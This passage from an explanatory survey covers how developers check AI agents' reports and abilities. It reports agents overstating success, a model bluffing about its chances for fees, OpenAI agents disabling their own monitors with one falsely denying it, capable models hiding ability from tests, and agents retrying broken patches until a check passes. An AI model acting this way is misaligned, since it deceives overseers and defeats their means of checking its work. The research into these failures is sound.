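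The length of a run was a better guide to success than the agent's claim. The stronger system's success claims were right 88% of the time when it finished within ten steps, and 41% of the time when it took more than fifty. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that uses similar signs, including the amount of text the model generates, unusual changes on the screen and phrases such as "going in circles". At a setting that raised a false alarm on 6.6% of successful runs, it caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended.

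The monitor missed failures that ended quickly and without visible trouble. In one document-editing task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on a wrong assumption about the required style. An agent trying to evade the monitor could also suppress many of the signs of trouble, so Kumar and colleagues advise against training an agent against its own monitor.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

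Yang and colleagues checked coding agents' reports against records of the agents' work and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported. The 37% is therefore not a rate of failed work, since an agent that runs half the tests and reports that everything works has made an unfaithful claim even if everything does work.

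The evidence on what kinds of false claim agents make comes from a different sample, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims that could be classified, 69% overstated success. The rest included misreported observations, evidence that did not belong to the claim, and faulty technical explanations. This sample leaves out every false claim that no user noticed. An admission also does not show that the agent knew the truth when it wrote the report, since many agents recheck their work only after a challenge.

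Software can find many of these claims without redoing the work. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a guide based on their categories and asked it to compare 419 reports with the records. It scored 93% on a measure that accounts for both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. This kind of check can expose claims that go beyond their evidence, but it helps less when the evidence itself is misleading, as when an agent passes a test that doesn't cover the fault.

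Training can also encourage favourable reports even when no agent works out what it would gain from them. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the results of an agent's actions. It began adding assurances of success to its simulated results, which raised its scores from an automated judge but did not make the simulation more accurate.

### An agent that earns a fee for being trusted

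In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) designed an experiment in which they knew exactly what information the agent had. A user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.5 in effort, or pay an AI agent 0.1 to try. The agent keeps the fee whether or not it succeeds.

The agent's chance of success is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. Only the agent knows which kind it faces, and it reports one of the two figures. The user gains from delegating if the chance of success is above 60%. There are two rounds, and she must delegate to learn whether the agent can deliver.

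Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would take a report of 85% as proof that the task was easy and blame any failure on bad luck. The agent could then report 85% on a hard task and collect the fee without harming its reputation.

The prospect of a second fee can restrain an agent whose reputation is fragile. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the first round and 1 − δ the weight on the second, and suppose a single failure would lose it the next job. Reporting 85% on a hard task, or bluffing, gains 0.1δ now. It costs 0.1(1 − δ) with a probability of 85%. The agent should therefore always bluff if

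δ > 0.85(1 − δ),

which means a δ above about 0.46. Below that, it should bluff on some hard tasks but not all, because a user who never met a bluff would forgive every failure. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure should always bluff.

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the agent's place for the first round. In the prompt, they gave the model the true chance of success, asked it to maximize its fees, and described it as a strategic agent whose reports need not be true. A formula determined the user's choices. Over about 4,000 trials with different values of δ and levels of initial trust, the model reported 85% on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones.

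The table shows how often it bluffed on hard tasks when the user started out willing to trust a high report.

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation survives a failure: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reputation survives a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Reputation is fragile: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Reputation is fragile: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

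The model bluffed more when the first round mattered most, as the theory predicts for a fragile reputation. It behaved much the same when its reputation was safe, and so gave up fees it could have had.

The prompt also asked the model to estimate its payoff from each report, and these estimates help to explain the shortfall. When the two estimates differed, the model chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time, but the estimates were too pessimistic. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, they implied a 68% chance on average that she would. In cases where the second fee was guaranteed, they included less than half of it.

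The model responded fairly consistently to incentives it had misjudged, although this result depends on the wording of the prompt. The rate of bluffing ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. In a version that had the model predict the user's response, it earned 18% less than the best available reports would have, mostly because it did not act on its predictions.

How much the bluffing matters to the user depends on how able the agent is. If 80% of tasks are easy for the agent, then at the measured rates, a report of 85% implies a true chance of success of about 76%, and the user should still delegate. If only 20% are easy, the same report implies a chance of about 36%, and she should do the task herself. Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she could gain from delegating to an honest agent, assuming that strategic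 agents always bluff in the second round. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent misreports, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its chances of correctly answering multiple-choice mathematics questions. The researchers asked each question once plainly and once as part of the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
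|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers that were right | 73% | 67% |
| Right answers among reports of 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The model was overconfident even with no fee at stake, which is miscalibration. The game widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 to 19 points, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The clearest evidence of strategic misreporting therefore comes from the first experiment, where the model could see its true chances. That experiment tested only one model, which was instructed to pursue fees, so it does not show that a coding agent at work pursues anything similar.

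### A false denial at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI described two of its agents weakening their own monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the first agent, which had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial.

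The denial was false, but its cause is unclear. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The agent may have lost track of what it had left out when it copied the code, or it may have been avoiding the consequences of admitting the omission. To tell which, OpenAI would need to know what information the agent was using when it answered, and whether it would have answered differently if an admission had no consequences for it.

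A programmer can check a denial like this against the code. Claims about what an agent can do are harder to check, and the difficulty depends on whether the agent claims to have an ability or to lack it.

### Why a test can refute "I can" but not "I can't"

Suppose an agent labels patches as safe or faulty, and it is given a safe patch and a nearly identical one that contains a fault. If the agent cannot tell them apart, it has to give both the same label, and one label will be wrong. A developer who tests it on both patches can therefore refute a false claim that it can tell them apart. But an agent that can tell them apart can still label both safe, and its answers will then match those of an agent that cannot.

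*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) generalizes this. It sorts all possible inputs into classes (a *partition*), with two inputs in the same class if the agent cannot tell them apart. It assumes that the agent's reply depends only on the class of the input. Two conclusions follow.

- *A test can expose overstated ability.* If two inputs are in the same class, the agent gives both the same reply. If no reply is right for both, the agent must fail on at least one of them.
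- *A capable agent can hide its ability.* Suppose a strong agent draws every distinction that a weaker agent draws, and perhaps more. Each of its classes then lies inside one of the weaker agent's classes. The strong agent can work out which of those larger classes an input belongs to, and give the reply the weaker agent would give. The two agents then behave identically on every input, so no test of behaviour can separate them.

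The second conclusion is about what is possible in principle. To imitate a weaker system exactly, the strong agent must know how that system would reply and be able to compute the reply. Mahran's model leaves out how hard this is and assumes that the agent carries nothing over from one test to the next. In practice an imitation may be imperfect, but a discrepancy shows only that the agent is not the particular system it resembles. It could be a different honest system with its own pattern of mistakes.

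Poor performance is bad evidence that an agent is hiding ability. Mahran considers an evaluator that tests agents on every distinction it can draw itself and suspects any agent that misses one. This evaluator will suspect every agent that really is weaker on some distinction, and will clear a stronger agent that successfully pretends to be only as capable as the evaluator.

Competence also requires more than telling inputs apart. A system that copies every input word for word distinguishes them all but can't do anything useful with them. The theory can show that an agent lacks something a task requires, but not that an agent with the right distinctions will do the task well.

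Evidence the agent doesn't control can help expose false reports. If an agent controls only one source of evidence, such as its own report, and the evaluator checks that all the sources agree, the agent can hide only distinctions that don't show up in the other sources. An agent that removes its monitor takes away one of those other sources. Researchers can also look for a distinction in the model's internal workings. Finding one shows that it is there, but if they find none, their method may have missed it.

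### Building the asymmetry into the rules

In the earlier theory of misreporting, an agent could send any message, whatever the truth. Economists can model the asymmetry by limiting which lies each agent can tell. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, does this with an agent's *type*, which includes everything it privately knows about its abilities and aims. Write τ ⪰ τ̂ if an agent of type τ can pass every check that an agent of type τ̂ can pass. The types it can claim to be are

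C(τ) = {τ̂ : τ ⪰ τ̂}.

Under *one-sided verification*, an agent can understate its ability but not overstate it. With three levels of skill, for example, a strong agent can claim any level, a middling agent can claim to be middling or weak, and a weak agent can claim only to be weak. Tian distinguishes this from monitoring, which provides evidence about the agent or its behaviour without limiting what the agent can claim.

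Tian proves that a developer who can commit to a procedure loses nothing by considering only procedures in which the agent's best strategy is to report its type honestly and then follow the recommended action. The procedure has to deter misreporting and disobedience in combination, because an agent might otherwise get a lenient assignment by understating its ability and then use the hidden ability in a way the developer did not plan for.

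Honest self-reports are easy to get when agents benefit from showing their ability. If stronger agents get more work and every agent wants more work, no agent gains by understating its ability, and one-sided verification prevents overstating. Honesty is harder to get when showing ability leads to tighter restrictions, because agents may then gain by understating it.

The earlier example of computing budgets shows the difference. The best cap was 80 hours for an agent that wanted 20 hours too many, and 90 for one that wanted 10 too many. If the strong agent is the one that wants only 10 extra hours, the developer can offer a cap of 90 to any agent that demonstrates strong ability, and 80 to the rest. The strong agent will demonstrate its ability because it wants the higher cap, and the weak agent can't, so the developer does as well as if it had known which was which.

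Now suppose the strong agent wants 20 extra hours and the weak one 10. The developer would like to cap the strong agent at 80 hours, but the strong agent can act weak and get 90. The developer's best option is to set the same cap for both, at about 84 hours if the two are equally likely.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) find the same pattern when an agent's capability determines which actions it can take. Tian builds on their static model. If more capable agents are less biased, testing before deployment gives the developer the same payoff as knowing each agent's capability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, asking agents to reveal their capability is futile, and the best policy is to give every agent the same permissions.

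### Capability claims and safety claims

A developer can check a claim that an agent can do a task by having the agent try it. One success shows that the agent has the ability, but measuring its reliability takes more tests. Inspecting a finished patch is simpler because the patch already exists and its value does not depend on the agent's preferences. This is why the one-third guarantee did not have to rely on the agent's own account of a patch's value.

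Safety claims often say that a model lacks an ability. A company might argue that its model is safe to release because it lacks the skill to break into a secured computer network. If the model fails every test of that skill, it may lack the skill or it may be holding back. Companies and regulators use the term *safety case* for a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Mahran concludes that a safety case cannot establish from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability, unless it assumes that the model cooperated with the tests. That assumption may well be reasonable for a given model, but the failed tests do not support it.

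In The Confidence Game, the model understated its chances on fewer than 2% of the easy tasks, but it earned its fee by appearing capable. A test that leads to restrictions when a model does well gives the model an incentive to appear less capable, so the low rate offers little reassurance about such tests.

Some safety claims avoid the problem because they do not depend on what the agent is unable to do. Tian distinguishes an agent's capability from its *authorization*, the set of actions the developer permits, and an agent can take only actions that fall within both. If a coding agent has no password for the customer database and cannot get one, the developer need not prove that it lacks the skill to misuse the data. But the developer must make sure, without relying on the agent's word, that the agent cannot change its own permissions.

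## Can a developer estimate what the rule needs, and how much does checking reveal?

The policies so far assume that the developer knows the odds for each option, knows what an inspection costs, and learns the truth by inspecting. The developer actually has to estimate the odds from past work or from the model itself. Costs are easier to estimate, since computing time has a price and reviewers have wages. The assumption about inspection is the least realistic, because most checks miss some faults.

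### Estimating the odds

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether a language model can choose well between checking and committing. In their simplest task, exactly one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The model can either verify a box, which multiplies any later reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, or commit to a box, which ends the game. A programmer who suspects several functions of causing a bug has a similar choice between writing a test and changing the code immediately.

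Unchecked acceptance is possible here, but the boxes are not independent, because an empty box makes the others more likely to hold the prize. Ding and colleagues give a simple cutoff: commit once the likeliest box has a probability q above γ. This is exact when two boxes remain. Verifying either of them locates the prize for certain and so earns γ, while committing earns q on average. With more boxes, the model may still be unsure after finding one empty, so verifying is worth less. If V is the best expected payoff from that point, the model should commit when

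q ≥ γ(q + (1 − q)V).

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the three boxes have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Committing to the first box earns 0.4. Verifying it first earns 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35, so the model should commit even though 40% is below the simple cutoff.

Ding and colleagues used the exact calculation to score Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 games with three boxes. The table shows how often the model followed the best policy.

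| | Odds withheld | Odds provided |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers at once | 11% | 20% |
| Model reasons first | 23% | 94% |

The low scores in the first column are expected, since a model can hardly follow the best policy without knowing the odds. The 20% is more informative because it means that knowing the odds helped little when the model did not reason about them.

Real tasks do not come with stated odds. In a second experiment, the model could answer a factual question from memory or first look up a document at the expense of some reward. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues compared its confidence with its results on earlier questions and fitted a correction, which reduced the gap to 3 points. With the corrected figure in its prompt, the model's average reward was 0.293 per question, compared with 0.283 without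 it, 0.226 for never looking anything up and 0.213 for always doing so.

A developer with enough past outcomes can correct a badly calibrated self-report and get usable odds from it. The correction would fail if the agent changed its reports in response to how the developer used them.

Wrong odds can also lower an agent's reward. In a third task, the model had to guess the format of a data file from its name, and could give up some reward to test its guess before running code. A small predictor trained on earlier files supplied the odds. An agent trained with these odds earned a reward of 0.269, compared with 0.259 for one trained without any. The agent without odds always tested first, however little running the code reduced its reward. When the researchers scrambled some of the predictions, the reward fell to 0.251, the same as with odds that treated all formats as equally likely. When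 they made the odds confidently wrong, it fell to 0.203.

### Learning the odds during the search

A developer can also start without odds and learn them from the options inspected so far. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies Weitzman's rule to a user who wants the best of several answers to the same prompt. Each new answer takes computing time, and a *reward model*, a second model trained to rate answers, scores it. All the answers come from the same distribution, so every unopened box has the same reservation value. The rule is to keep generating answers until one scores at least that value.

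For example, suppose each answer costs 1 and scores follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, so that many are low and a few are very high. The reservation value is then μ × ln(μ). With a mean of 20, this is about 60. One answer in 20 scores that high, and the user's average net gain is 60. A user who wrongly believed that the mean was 40 would keep searching for a score of 148. Only one answer in 1,600 scores that high, so the search would cost about ten times what the answer was worth.

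The user can avoid this by revising the threshold after each answer. In the method of Kalayci and colleagues, the user recalculates the highest reservation value that is still plausible and stops once the best score so far exceeds it. This errs towards generating a few answers too many. For exponentially distributed scores, they prove that the average loss from not knowing the distribution is at most a multiple of the mean score, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as the true reservation value stays within the plausible range.

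In tests on 200 prompts with four open language models and two reward models, a practical version matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers while generating 15–35% fewer. Quality here means the reward model's score, so an answer that scores well counts as good even if it isn't.

### Choosing between a cheap check and an expensive one

A developer often has several ways to check a response. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, consider a stream of responses, several cheap verifiers that make mistakes, and an expensive *oracle* that they assume is always right. Their method is given the costs and learns how reliable each verifier is. It handles each response as follows.

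1. Pick one cheap verifier at random, favouring those that have done well for their cost.
2. Combine its score with a second signal, the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with this one.
3. Accept the response if the combined score is above an upper threshold, reject it if the score is below a lower one, and otherwise ask the oracle.
4. Occasionally ask the oracle about an accepted or rejected response as well.
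5. Use the oracle's verdict to adjust that verifier's thresholds and its chance of being picked again.

The fourth step resembles the random audits discussed earlier, but its purpose is to learn rather than deter. Without it, the developer might never discover that a verifier was accepting wrong answers with high confidence.

The developer sets one target for the share of wrong responses the method accepts and another for the share of correct responses it rejects. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, both shares stay below their targets plus a margin that shrinks as each verifier handles more responses. This holds even if the questions or the quality of the responses change over time. They also compare the method with the single verifier that would have been best in hindsight, using a measure that combines cost with accuracy. The method's total shortfall grows with the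 square root of the number of responses, so its average shortfall per response shrinks towards zero.

The first target does not directly limit the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If 30% of responses are wrong and the method just meets targets of 20%, the wrong responses it accepts make up 6% of all responses, and the correct ones it accepts make up 56%. About one in ten accepted responses is therefore wrong, and an agent that submits more wrong responses will raise that share.

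In the experiments, the two verifiers were small language models that cost 0.1 and 0.2 per response, and the oracle cost 1. The table gives the average cost per response and the share of wrong responses accepted, with both targets at 20%.

| Task | Cheaper verifier alone | Dearer verifier alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.37 (77%) | 0.34 (58%) | 0.31 (16%) |
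| Logic puzzles | 0.37 (56%) | 0.40 (84%) | 0.37 (18%) |
| Trivia | 0.29 (40%) | 0.34 (33%) | 0.28 (20%) |
| Algebra | 0.27 (48%) | 0.37 (26%) | 0.26 (14%) |

The combined method costs 63–74% less than asking the oracle every time, but only 2–10% less than the better of the two single verifiers. Its main advantage is that it accepts far fewer wrong answers. Some of that advantage probably comes from the agreement signal rather than from switching between verifiers. On the competition problems, the verifiers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83 out of 1, so a high score alone was weak evidence that an answer was right. The savings also depend on the oracle's cost, which the researchers set at 1 even where the oracle was a simple grading program.

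### Do language models check when it pays?

A developer might let another model decide whether to check. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 scenarios about working with imperfect partners. The prompts state every cost and probability, so the researchers could calculate the best action exactly. In 74 of the scenarios, the model first decides whether to pay to test one of two partners, one of whom might later be replaced. Testing was the best choice in 42 of these scenarios and a waste of money in the other 32.

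| Model | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |

Overall, the models tested in 48% of the cases where they should not have, and skipped the test in only 7% of the cases where they should have run it. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would not have been worth running even for free, because no result could have improved a later decision. In the one-option test, such an inspection avoids no loss. In another scenario, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol ran a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by an average of 0.046.

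Some of the same models overlooked information that the work itself would have revealed. In one scenario, the model could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, at an immediate expected cost of 1.84, or follow one adviser at 1.86. Only following one adviser would reveal which adviser was right, and that information lowered the expected cost of all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Claude Sonnet 5 reserved both routes, and it chose the immediate saving in 14 of 15 scenarios of this kind. But when Chu and Huang offered similar information as a separate audit in seven matching scenarios, it bought the audit every time.

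In 24 other scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability that each partner was reliable. This helped much less than it had in the box game, possibly because these models could already work out the probabilities from the rules, whereas the player of the box game could not. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but got five newly wrong.

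In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) studied a decision with higher stakes. A model in charge of launching a product, such as a medical system, could look at safety evidence first or launch at once. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned 0. Tafveez varied the penalty for looking, the probability of finding a problem and how serious the problem would be. Claude Opus 4.8 looked at the evidence first in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

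If every problem would cause a failure after launch, looking would avoid an average loss of 150 points times the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. If looking deducts 30 points, it is well worth doing at 70% but not at 10%. But raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased the rate of looking by at most 21 percentage points for any model.

The models responded much more to severity. o3 looked in 15% of cases when the possible problem was negligible and 89% when it was serious. This makes sense, since a negligible problem would not justify stopping the launch. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 looked in 85% of the negligible cases.

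The cost of looking also had a large effect on how often the models looked. In a follow-up with 50 selected scenarios, all four models always looked when it was free and a finding would create no further duties. When looking cost 60 points, the rate fell to between 18% and 72%. When looking was free but a finding could delay or cancel the launch, o3 looked 40% of the time. Its rate rose to 86% when a finding still had to be dealt with but could not lead to cancellation. An agent with a stake in the launch may therefore be a poor choice to decide whether anyone should check it.

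The models' explanations did not reliably reflect these decisions. Tafveez raised the probability of a problem to 70% in cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had chosen not to look. The model mentioned the increase in more than 90% of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure?

In the patch example, the developer should stop inspecting if fewer than 5% of patches fail. Suppose the developer has inspected n patches and all of them worked. If the true failure rate were p and the patches were independent, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more at 95% confidence, the developer needs this probability to be at most 5%:

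n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even a good agent may fail at least one of the 59 trials. If 2% of its patches fail, all 59 will work only 30% of the time. The developer can allow for one failure, but then needs 93 trials.

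Making each inspection cheaper does not reduce the total cost of this evidence. Suppose a failure costs the developer L and an inspection costs c. Inspection stops being worthwhile when the failure rate falls below c/L. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 3L/c inspections that find no failures, which cost about 3L in total. The developer therefore spends about three times the loss from one failure, or about 600 for the patches, before it can justify accepting patches unchecked. These inspections also catch any failures along the way, but the developer saves nothing on inspection until they are finished.

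The trials are also evidence only about similar tasks, and only if the agent behaves the same way once the inspections stop.

Checking an agent's stated confidence takes even more data than checking its failure rate. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies how accurately anyone can estimate calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The auditor has to compare the two at every level of confidence, which spreads the evidence thinly. Let m be the number of answers the auditor has checked and ε the model's error rate, and let L now stand for how quickly the gap can change between nearby confidence levels. Wang proves that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the best achievable accuracy in the worst case is

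(Lε/m)^(1/3).

MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, has 14,042 items. For a model that gets 15% of them wrong, the formula with L = 1 gives about 2.2 percentage points, which is only a rough guide because the formula leaves out a constant. The same questions measure the model's accuracy to within about 0.6 points.

As models improve, the auditor needs more data to keep the uncertainty small compared with the error rate. Estimating calibration error to within ε takes on the order of L/ε² checked answers. With L = 1 and ε equal to the error rate, that is about 100 answers at an error rate of 10% and 10,000 at 1%. Just detecting a calibration error as large as ε takes on the order of 1/ε answers. With many fewer, the auditor will probably see no mistakes, so no method can reliably detect the calibration error.

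The auditor can do better by choosing which confidence levels to test. The limit then becomes √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. For 10,000 answers, an error rate of 16% and L = 2.5, the formulas give 0.4 points if the auditor chooses the levels and 3.4 points otherwise. In a test on three models with 2,000 MMLU answers each, choosing the levels gave errors of 0.8 to 0.9 points.

Wang also proves that no amount of self-evaluation can replace checked answers. The proof compares two cases in which a model produces the same outputs with the same confidence but is right more often in one. An evaluator who sees only the outputs must give the same estimate in both cases, so at least one estimate is wrong.

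Wang applies this to language models that judge other models' answers without knowing the correct ones. That conclusion is too strong for questions the judge can answer itself, because a judge that can do a sum will notice when the answer is wrong. The proof does apply to a judge with no independent way to tell whether an answer is right.

### When the check can be wrong

Suppose an inspection never rejects a working patch but passes a fraction f of broken ones, called the *false-pass rate*. In the patch example, inspecting then avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × (1 − f) × 200 = 40 × (1 − f). The table shows the effect of f when an inspection costs 10 and accepting unchecked earns 40.

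| False-pass rate | Loss avoided | Payoff from inspecting | Share of passed patches that are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 70 | 0% |
| 25% | 30 | 60 | 6% |
| 50% | 20 | 50 | 11% |
| 75% | 10 | 40 | 16% |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 20% |

At a false-pass rate of 75%, the developer does just as well by accepting every patch unchecked. The cheaper verifier in Hajihashemi and Shen's experiment accepted 77% of the wrong answers to competition problems. A check that passed the same share of broken patches would not be worth running here.

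False alarms reduce the value of inspecting further. If the check with a 25% false-pass rate also rejects 10% of working patches, the developer loses another 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average, and the payoff from inspecting falls from 60 to 52. In general, let p be the probability that a patch is broken, L the loss if the developer adopts a broken one, G the gain from a working one and r the share of working patches that the check rejects. If rejecting a patch earns 0, inspecting is at least as good as accepting unchecked when

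p(1 − f)L − (1 − p)rG ≥ c.

It must also be at least as good as rejecting the patch outright, which requires

(1 − p)(1 − r)G − pfL ≥ c.

With f and r both at 0, these are the two conditions of the one-option test for this patch.

A patch that passes may deserve a second inspection. When the check with a 25% false-pass rate and no false alarms passes a patch, the patch is still broken 6% of the time. An exact inspection would then avoid an average loss of 11.8, so it would be worth its cost of 10. Repeating the imperfect check would avoid only 8.8, even if its errors were independent from one run to the next. If the check always misses the same kind of fault, as a test suite does when it leaves out part of the code, repeating it won't reveal that fault.

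The developer may also tolerate some false passes. Huang and colleagues model a worker who catches more errors with more effort, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that spending t on an inspection catches a broken patch with probability 1 − e^(−t/10). The developer should then spend about 14, which catches 75% of broken patches. Beyond that, catching more of them would cost more than it is worth.

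False passes also make rare failures harder to rule out. With a false-pass rate of 25%, checks catch only three quarters of failures, so the developer needs about 4/p clean trials instead of 3/p to rule out a failure rate of p or higher.

An agent that wants its patches adopted makes the problem worse. With exact inspection, the agent has no reason to submit a broken patch, and the developer's payoff is 72. If a quarter of broken patches pass inspection and rejection is the only penalty, the agent gains by submitting every broken patch, and the developer's payoff falls to 60. Of the 12 lost, 10 come from adopting broken patches and 2 from inspecting patches that the agent would otherwise have withheld.

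If the agent can run the check, it can keep trying versions until one passes. With five different broken versions, each with an independent 25% chance of passing, at least one will pass 76% of the time. Inspecting the version the agent submits then avoids a loss of only 9.5, which is less than the inspection costs. The developer can prevent this by keeping the final check where the agent cannot run it.
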